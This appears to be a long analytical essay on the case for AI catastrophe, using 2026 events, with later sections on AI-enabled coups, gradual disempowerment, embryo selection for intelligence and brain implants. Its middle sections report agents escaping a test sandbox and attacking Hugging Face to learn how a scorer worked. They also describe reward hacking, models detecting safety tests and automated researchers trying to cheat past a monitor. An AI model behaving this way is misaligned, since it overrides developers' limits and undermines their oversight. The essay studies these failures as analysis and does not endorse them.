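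Extra money, materials and computing power also help with most large tasks. The machine could harm people without any ill will towards them, because it may have another use for the land, energy and matter they depend on. Yudkowsky thought molecular nanotechnology would make this especially dangerous, since a machine that could rearrange matter quickly would not need armies, blackmail or human helpers.

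The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine this premise in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and prefer choices that gave it more options later. He found no similar tendency to gather resources or preserve itself, and concluded that the premise gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

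Gallow's result counts against the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to grab resources. It applies less to the goals companies are likely to give their machines. Companies want systems that run businesses, do research and complete long projects without help, and more money, access and time would help with those tasks.

### What training produces

Yudkowsky divides design failures into two kinds. In a technical failure, the system doesn't work the way its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, it works as planned but the plan was bad, as when a communist programs a machine to impose communism on everyone.

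Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines whose basic emotion is love for people, learned partly by recognising happy human faces. Yudkowsky replied that a machine trained on pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, since the pictures would fit that goal as well as the intended one. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Even if Hibbard was right about his own proposal, any finite set of examples fits more than one goal, and developers see only a machine's behaviour.

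Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sweetness and sex. Once people had the technology, they made artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which let them enjoy both without taking in calories or having children. By analogy, an AI that behaved as its trainers wanted during training might satisfy its drives in a quite different way once it had more options.

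Natural selection can't look ahead, inspect a brain or correct a fault on purpose, but AI developers can do all three to some extent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks evidence and that hardly any observation could count against its story. They have a point about current systems, because the argument counts a model's bad behavior as support and attributes good behavior to the model still being too weak to do otherwise. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who agrees with about half of the book, similarly finds that the book proves less than it claims and relies on two unstated premises.

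### Learning from mistakes

Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from its failures, as when investigators find out why a bridge collapsed and later bridges are built better. The fourth premise is that this method stops working when the failed device can prevent its own repair. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the difference between the systems developers can safely test, which are too weak to take over, and the first system strong enough to do so. A safety method has to work on that first system without having been tested on one that strong.

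Speed doesn't affect whether goals and abilities can vary independently, or whether a particular goal gives a machine reasons to seek power. A fast transition does make the problem of unreliable training worse, because developers have less time to understand a fault before they build the next system. Speed matters most to the last premise. Suppose a company needs three months to find and fix a serious fault. It has time for 40 rounds of repair if systems take ten years to go from human-level ability to being able to overpower humanity, but only two if they take six months.

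A slow transition would therefore weaken the argument considerably, but it would not remove the gap, because somebody would still have to build the first system that could win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, and hope that people with enhanced intelligence might eventually solve the problem.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

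OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, during training. Two staff members of METR, which measures AI abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the events of July. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

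The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. In fact, the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

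This supports a modest form of the second premise. Agents with different tasks all looked for access and passwords because these would be useful for almost anything they might try next. They acted without malice, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were much less keen to preserve themselves than to gain access. Some gathered information for the others by taking risks that ruined their own runs, which a machine that cared only about its own task would be unlikely to do.

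The evidence on training is stronger. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Many agents also recognised in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond what anyone had asked of them, but continued. This is consistent with the argument that an AI can know what its developers want and still not do it.

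We can't infer from the incident how often such agents misbehave in ordinary use. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started used the message board, and many of those had impossible tasks. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, a small minority of agents was enough to break into another company's servers, and agents' average behaviour is a poor measure of safety when they can recruit one another.

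The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. People eventually stopped the agents and studied what had happened, the kind of learning that a decisive failure would prevent. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. Its monitoring first flagged unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The agents' speed left the people responsible for them more than a week behind. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

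After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the main model and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. It also began isolating its test environments more strictly and using much more computing power to monitor what agents write as they reason, partly because of the abilities of its forthcoming model, Astra. These measures protect only OpenAI's own systems, but the company expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

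These systems show that highly capable agents can pursue a badly chosen aim for days and that their developers may not notice. None of them was a superintelligence or came close to overpowering humanity. It is still unclear whether a far more capable system would develop lasting aims of its own, or would understand its developers' intentions so well that such faults disappeared.

### Amodei's reply

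Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers, on 26 January 2026, about six months before the attack. In it he returns to his "country of geniuses", now with 50 million members, and argues that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether it would choose to.

Amodei says that people who argue disaster is inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that AI models are messier than this. A model first learns from a huge amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training mostly selects and shapes one of these. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the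 model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

He sees a less specific danger rather than an inevitable disaster. Models develop odd behaviours for many reasons, and some will be persistent and harmful. A model might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction, or take a moral idea so far that it justifies killing people. In one Anthropic experiment, models learned to cheat on training tasks after being told not to, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if they had concluded that they were bad. The researchers solved this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it helped them study the training environment. The result is encouraging but also unsettling, because few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution.

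This reply is strongest against the second premise and against the idea that training always produces a single-minded schemer. The July incident fits parts of both accounts. The agents reasoned from ends to means much as Yudkowsky would expect, but they also squabbled, lost track of their original tasks and were generally inclined to help their "peers", which seems closer to Amodei's personas. Amodei largely accepts a weaker form of the third premise, since he says developers can't yet control what training produces.

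He also gives reasons to worry about the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was taking a safety test. When researchers altered another model internally so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. Good test results before release may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave afterwards. He adds that good AIs might not keep bad ones in check, because companies use similar training methods and many systems might fail in the same way at once.

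Amodei's proposed defences are training in character and values, methods for looking inside models, continuous monitoring, and laws that require companies to disclose what they find. His goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its written principles. Even rare breaches could add up across many copies. If a million copies each did ten tasks a day and broke the rules once in a million tasks, they would commit ten breaches every day. Amodei runs a company that profits from building these systems, though he concedes more to the pessimists in his essay than he would need to if he were only promoting his product.

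### Can AI do the safety work?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) bears on whether training can produce the behaviour developers want. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each fault, five copies of the researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

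The main score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For instance, a model that improved from 40 to 85 per cent on a test would have closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Each fault had three to five such tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero.

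Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers reduced all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For deception, they closed 85 per cent on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers averaged 20 per cent. The humans were at a disadvantage because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best methods also worked on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

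These results count against the strongest form of the third premise, that developers can't reliably change what a model does. They also suggest that safety research might speed up along with AI, which would make a fast transition less dangerous. But the study chose faults that public tests can already measure, and deliberately left out problems where people can't easily tell whether a solution works. Developers couldn't use this approach on a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues also found that improving the score on one test did not carry over to others.

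A monitor found that the automated researchers had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 work records, or 2.4 per cent. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it might share the researchers' blind spots. The team did not test whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks, which is where OpenAI's agents picked up some of their bad habits. The study does not weaken the fourth premise, because each of its methods worked only after many failed attempts.

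### How sure does one have to be?

The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires near-certainty about each of the argument's four premises. If someone gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. If they give each premise an even chance, it is about 6 per cent.

In Bostrom's simplest model, with risk falling by 10 per cent a year as in the earlier example, the first of those two people should want to wait about 12 years and the second should want to launch at once. The evidence available in 2026 doesn't settle which of them is closer to the truth.

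Multiplying probabilities in this way can also understate a danger, because it counts only one path to disaster. There may be many, as Amodei argues in his point about strange behaviours. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI ability. Two of the most discussed catastrophes don't require a machine to rebel.

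### A small group seizes power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe one way a fast AI transition could be a disaster in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by Forethought. Until now, anyone who seized a country has needed help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse orders, and workers can strike. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could seize power without persuading anybody to help.

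Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal to its head instead of to the law. Someone might build secret loyalties into a system, which could pass them on when it helps to design later systems, including military ones. And a few people might have access to abilities that nobody else could match, such as strategic planning, hacking or weapons design. The culprits might be company executives, officials or a head of state who holds office legally.

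Better alignment doesn't reduce the risk of a coup and might increase it. If "aligned" means that a system does what its controller wants, a perfectly aligned system would be the ideal tool for a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. Amodei also lists the seizure of power as a separate danger in his essay.

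Speed can turn a small lead into a large one. If AI takes ten years to improve greatly, a company that is six months ahead has a modest advantage. If the same improvement takes six months, the company could be ahead by all of it before courts, legislatures or rivals know what it has. The main doubt is whether a plotter could command enough physical force. Armies and police forces may be slow to hand weapons to machines, and the plotter would have to defeat or deceive those that still had human crews.

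### People stop being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity might lose control without a coup or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI could fill all these roles more cheaply, there would be less pressure to look after human interests, even if no laws changed.

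Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work often has less reason to educate or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the separate losses to reinforce one another. People with less economic power would have less political influence, which would make it harder for them to pass laws protecting their remaining income. Companies and governments that kept people in charge might fall behind those that didn't, so a gradual loss could become permanent even though hardly anyone wanted it.

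One reply is that people could keep ownership of the machines, keep their votes, and have loyal AI advisers warn them when their influence was slipping. This would help a great deal if the systems served the public as a whole, but less if most people owned little or if their advisers were made by the same companies that gain from replacing people. The oil precedent is imperfect, since some oil-rich countries, such as Norway, have remained well-governed democracies. But Norway built its institutions before it found oil, and a fast transition would give other countries little time to build comparable ones first.

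A slow transition would give people longer to notice the change and write new rules, but the economic pressure would remain. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a sudden jump in intelligence, so slowing AI down would protect against it less fully than against a single AI failure that cannot be undone.

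## The case for raising human intelligence by biological means first

Yudkowsky and Soares want cleverer humans to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom also favoured enhancing humans first. TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives one of the fullest recent defences of this idea. He thinks the most promising form of human intelligence amplification (HIA) is reprogenetics, which he defines in *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) as biotechnology that lets parents make choices about their future children's genomes.

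### Why humans before machines

AI developers have to give human values to a mind that may start with none. Enhanced children would not pose that problem, or not to the same degree. An embryo chosen from ten is one its parents might have had by chance, so the child should have the usual range of human feelings. Some clever people are cruel, but families, schools and courts have long experience of dealing with them. Enhancement would also be slow enough for doctors and parents to see how the first children turned out before many more were born. Unlike an AI, an enhanced person could not quickly make many copies of herself.

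TsviBT argues that extra intelligence helps more with difficult good ends than with bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build AI of any kind can survive their failures and learn from them, but people who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they need good theory and foresight. Another of his posts, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets a goal of many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and no test can measure it.

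He also uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Someone who thinks greater intelligence would increase the danger should say whether lower intelligence would reduce it. If they think it would not, they must believe that humanity already happens to have the safest level. The test works well against people who simply prefer things as they are, but not against someone who thinks a less intelligent humanity would be safer for now because it would take longer to build AI.

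TsviBT's other arguments are weaker. He says that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, companies would find it harder to justify taking risks with AI. But companies also want AI because it might be cheaper and faster than human staff. He also thinks that more intelligent leaders of AI companies would see the danger sooner, though he concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

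### Choosing the best of ten

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for several days. They take a few cells from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta, and a laboratory reads the DNA. A computer calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo to implant.

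Researchers build such scores by comparing the genomes and test results of many adults. The comparison can mislead because a variant may be common in well-off families without raising intelligence. Parents choosing among their embryos need a score that predicts differences between siblings, so researchers check whether the sibling with the higher score usually does better.

Siblings differ because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. If couples pair up at random, the genetic variance among siblings is half the variance in the population. Each embryo's predicted IQ is therefore the family average plus a random deviation. Call the standard deviation of these predictions *s*. A randomly chosen embryo has the family average in expectation, while the best of *n* embryos exceeds it by

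expected gain = *E*ₙ × *s*

where *E*ₙ is the average size of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 3.24 for a thousand.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

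The figure of 7.5 assumes very good prediction. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. If additive genetic effects account for half of it, they contribute 112.5. Siblings have half of that variance among them, 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. The calculation gives parents a score that captures every one of these effects. For a score that predicts a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, the spread is

*s* = 15 × √(*R*²/2)

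Real scores predict much less. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that common variants could explain at least a third of the variance, in which case choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 9 IQ points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a study of siblings that puts the ceiling at 14 per cent of the variance, and says published scores had reached only 4.9 per cent.

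The company Herasight has since reported a better score. Its preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, compared 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 736 pairs of American children aged nine and ten. After correcting for the unreliability of the tests, it estimated a within-family correlation of 0.448 between the score and underlying ability. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variance that the score explains, about 20 per cent.

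| Basis of the estimate | Share of variance predicted | Spread among embryos (*s*) | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Gwern's estimate for common variants | 33% | 6.1 points | 9 points |
| Herasight's score, corrected | 20% | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.0 points | 6 points |
| Older published scores | 4.9% | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |

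Herasight's result appears to exceed Gusev's ceiling mainly because of the correction for the test's imperfect measurement of ability. Without it, the correlation in UK Biobank is 0.355, which amounts to 12.6 per cent of the variance and a gain of 5.8 points. Gusev estimates the gain in test scores, whereas Herasight estimates the gain in the underlying ability. Herasight has not published its full method, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the score.

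Couples will often gain less than the table suggests. Gusev calls ten healthy embryos an optimistic number. With five, Herasight's score would give about 5.5 points. The score's correlation with ability also fell to 64 per cent of its usual size among African American children. If it fell as much within families, the gain from ten embryos would be under 5 points. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

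Even so, a small rise in the average would produce many more people with very high IQs. If every child gained 7.3 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would more than quadruple. But IVF accounts for only 2 to 3 per cent of births in the United States, and if only those children gained, the number above 145 would rise by about a tenth. One round of selection would therefore be far too little for the plan.

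### Repeated selection and editing

Shulman and Bostrom described a way to fit many generations of selection into a few years. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would

1. choose the embryos with the best scores,
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less,
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos, and
4. repeat the process until the changes were large enough.

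Only the last embryos would become children. Each new cross shuffles the DNA of the chosen embryos, so some of the next embryos score higher than either parent. At 11.5 points a round, five rounds would add about 57 points in less than three years. At the 7.3 points that Herasight's score might support, an average family would need 15 rounds to reach TsviBT's target. Both estimates are too optimistic, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. Researchers also build the scores from data on ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the scores still work for combinations of variants that no one has ever had.

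According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. It cites an older forecast that put the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. Repeated crosses among a few embryos would also bring out harmful recessive genes, so a laboratory would need many donors. The children would then share less DNA with the couple raising them, which many couples would not want.

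Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of relying on a chance combination of variants. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, 100 edits would add 20 points. But researchers would have to know which variants cause the difference, whereas a polygenic score can use markers that merely lie near them. Each edit might also hit the wrong place or damage the DNA around it, so an embryo with 100 edits would carry many times the risk of an embryo with one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited at a single gene, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

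### What companies sell and what the law allows

*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author declares conflicts of interest, describes the market for embryo selection. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021, and Orchid began reading embryos' whole genomes in 2023. Both companies scored embryos for disease but not for intelligence. In 2025 Nucleus began predicting IQ, height and eye colour from Genomic Prediction's data. Herasight followed with an intelligence score, and said that using it to choose an embryo would add 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five embryos, on top of about $15,000 for IVF.

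Herasight has accused Nucleus of misleading customers and has accused other rivals of inflating their results. Nobody has followed children born from selected embryos to adulthood, so these claims rest on results from adults and siblings. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and says most of the data come from modelling. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* advised against routinely using the screening alone to choose embryos. That study concerned breast cancer, but its doubts about long-term effects and about scores that work less well among relatives also apply to intelligence.

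As of 2025, no federal law in the United States stops parents from choosing embryos by predicted IQ. British law allows clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions, which rules out selecting for intelligence. Britain also bans implanting edited embryos, and since 2015 the United States Congress has used spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of them. Companies can therefore sell embryo selection, which offers small gains, in the United States, but editing, which might achieve more, has no legal route to a clinic in either country.

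Selecting for intelligence could also have side effects, because a gene that helps with one trait may harm another. Gusev notes a genetic link between intelligence and anorexia. The Astral Codex Ten post replies that parents are delighted when a child turns out clever by chance, even though the same link applies. That is a good answer for choosing the best of ten embryos, which all fall within ordinary human variation, but a poor one for fifteen rounds of selection, which would go beyond that range.

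### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

*New Paper* (2013), from Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, said that iterated embryo selection might produce a wiser humanity that was more likely to build safe AI. But it might also speed up work on AI in general more than work on safe AI, because safe AI work is harder to divide among many people working in parallel.

TsviBT set out the case against his own view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He worries most about research into fundamentally new kinds of AI. Such research depends heavily on exceptional ability, and regulators would struggle to find it because it doesn't need a large data centre. Regulation depends instead on explaining the danger, persuading voters and negotiating with other countries. Most of the people who do that work are already alive and would not be enhanced. Cleverer AI researchers might therefore make progress faster than others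 could regulate it.

Speeding up all research equally wouldn't change which project finishes first. Suppose dangerous AI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If cleverer researchers did both kinds of work one and a half times as fast, dangerous AI would arrive after 20 years and the solution after almost 27. Enhancement would help only if it sped up safety research much more than work on dangerous AI, or if something other than a shortage of ideas held back dangerous AI. For example, if governments banned dangerous AI for 30 years and the ban held however clever the developers were, the solution would arrive about three years before the ban ended.

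TsviBT replies that if society turns cleverness towards dangerous ends, fixing society is a hard problem that also needs more intelligence. This may be true, but one could say the same of any harm that intelligence does, so it gives no reason to expect the repair to come before the damage. He also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to people with good intentions would be unfair and probably impossible. That makes his case more honest, but its success then depends on what clever people in general choose to do.

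### Persson and Savulescu's objection

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 article, and later in their book *Unfit for the Future*, that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless people's morals improve as well. Their main premise is that doing harm is easier than doing good. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to kill on a huge scale, and only one of them has to be willing. If one person in a million would use such knowledge, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that a group of 1,000 people who have it includes anyone who would, while a group of 10 million would include about ten. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, possibly with drugs or genetic methods.

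TsviBT agrees that doing good is harder than doing harm, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks good projects are therefore most in need of clever people. Which conclusion is right depends on what prevents mass killing now. If the reason is that few people have the skill, enhancement would remove that protection, and Persson and Savulescu are right to worry. If many people already have the skill and only defences are missing, more intelligence should help the defenders. The answer may well differ between pathogens and AI, for example.

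John Harris, another philosopher, replied that moral improvement comes largely through reasoning and education, and that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away people's freedom. Another difficulty, which TsviBT notes, is that people can raise only what they can measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than kindness. If moral enhancement had to come first, cognitive enhancement might wait indefinitely.

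### Unequal access

Rich parents could afford enhancement first. The Astral Codex Ten post answers that the price of new technology usually falls. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and about $100 in 2025. But IVF has barely become cheaper in 25 years. Governments could pay for it, as Israel does, though it would still require weeks of hormones and minor surgery.

Whether unequal access would create castes depends on the size of the gain. If one group averaged 7.3 IQ points more than another, a random member of the enhanced group would outscore a random member of the other about 63 per cent of the time, so the groups would overlap heavily, and schooling and luck would still matter much. With a gap of 60 points, the figure would be 99.8 per cent. The methods that might produce the researchers Yudkowsky wants could therefore also divide humanity, unless nearly everyone could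 use them. Many people might refuse. In surveys cited by *Iterated embryo selection*, between 13 and 28 per cent of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that attitudes to IVF were similar until the first healthy IVF baby was born in 1978.

### Why the plan depends on delaying AI

Even without these problems, the children would have to grow up. A critic commenting on *New cause area* estimates that an enhanced child would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If iterated selection became available in 2035, the first people it produced would start work around 2060. A former researcher in the field, commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, thinks germline engineering could do a lot but doubts there is time for even one generation.

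TsviBT disagrees. In a reply to another critic of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he says there is quite a substantial chance that AGI will take long enough. He also argues that making enhancement available ten years earlier would help even if the work took 40 or 50 years. If AGI had a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, enhanced researchers who would be ready in 40 years would have about a 30 per cent chance of being ready before AGI. If they were ready in 30 years, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

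If the yearly chance of AGI is 10 per cent, however, the same ten-year improvement would raise the chance of researchers being ready in time only from 1.5 to 4 per cent. Halving the yearly chance of AGI to 5 per cent would then help far more, giving researchers who were ready in 30 years a 21 per cent chance of being in time. If AI is likely to advance quickly, therefore, biological enhancement can contribute much only if AI is delayed. TsviBT's account of Yudkowsky's plan already assumes such a delay and treats it as unstable.

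The delay would also mean more deaths, which is Bostrom's main concern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Even at today's death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would die within 30 years. Embryo selection would help them only through discoveries the enhanced children later made.

Methods that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and TsviBT says brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for projects in human intelligence amplification, he still gives reprogenetics most of the space, because he thinks it is quite likely to work and because parents already have another reason to want it, protecting their children from disease.

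## The case for brain interfaces and brain emulation first

Brain implants and whole brain emulation could both start with adults, so neither would require waiting for a new generation to grow up. Some people want one of these technologies to arrive before superintelligent AI because they hope the first minds far more intelligent than ours would then have started out human and would still value what people value.

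### Joining people to machines

Elon Musk founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of the company's first patient, Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. The slide presentation *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a merger much like the one Kurzweil forecast, in which the electronic part of the mind takes over nearly all the thinking as the connection improves. Its reason for claiming that "it's all still you" is that people already treat a bicycle or a keyboard as part of themselves.

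In the last stage, however, competition and the danger from AI push people to give up the biological part. Whether humans were still in charge would then depend on whether the electronic part pursued what its owner had wanted, which is the alignment problem again. Misalignment might even be harder to notice in this case, because an interface that sends signals into a brain could also change what its owner wants.

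### What implants could do by 2026

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, with flexible electrodes that a surgical robot threads into the brain areas that control the hands and arms. Software turns the activity of nearby neurons into commands for a computer, a phone or a robotic arm. According to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. Its trials are open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates.

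Several participants in Neuralink's brain implant trials have conveyed 8 to 10 bits of information a second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one passed 10 bits in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and another has fed himself with a robotic arm. A newer trial aims to restore speech. Some of the first patient's electrode threads pulled back after surgery, but Neuralink says it has since improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm. All of these figures come from the company.

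In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin a "pivotal" trial in people with the paralysing disease ALS. Companies use these late-stage trials to seek approval. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that Neuralink calls this the first such trial of an implantable interface in the country. Neuralink already had more than 30 participants by then. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. The company's announcement did not give the trial's size or length.

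The best brain implants so far let a paralysed person use a computer about as well as someone with a mouse. This helps patients greatly but doesn't make anyone cleverer. Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on its ethics that the "killer app" for implants is still replacing lost functions. A healthy person who wanted a newer implant would have to return to hospital to have the old one removed.

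### Why a faster connection may not help much

Bostrom doubts implants partly because the senses already work well, but also, as *SRG 4* explains, because brain surgery is risky and a better connection would leave the brain's other limits in place. In *Superintelligence* he notes that the retina can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second. That is about a million times as much as Neuralink's participants send out. Extra information would be of little use unless the parts of the brain that interpret it, which are most of the brain, also improved. A device that could do their job would be a human-level AI, which would not need to be implanted. Bostrom also doubts that people could download ideas from one another, since each brain stores concepts in its own way.

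In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya compares humans with bonobos. The two species have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information enters and leaves their brains at similar rates. The difference in what they can do comes from how their brains are organised, so even a perfect implant would not give a bonobo a human's abilities.

People take in information much faster than they can express it, so an implant that read the brain might help even if one that wrote to it did not. The gain would be modest, though. If a researcher spends a fifth of her working time typing, drawing and clicking, an implant that made all of that instantaneous would let her do 25 per cent more work, because she would still have to think at her usual speed.

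Speed is also a problem for plans to keep humans in charge. In one such plan, the person acts roughly as the emotional part of a joint mind, and the AI carries out their wishes. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) objects that such a mind would often have to wait for its human part, while a separate AI would not. He thinks the plan might work better if the human part were already software, because it could then run faster and be connected without surgery.

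### How emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) remains the starting point for most work on the subject. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains that emulation needs three technologies: one to scan a brain, one to turn the scan into a model, and one to run the model.

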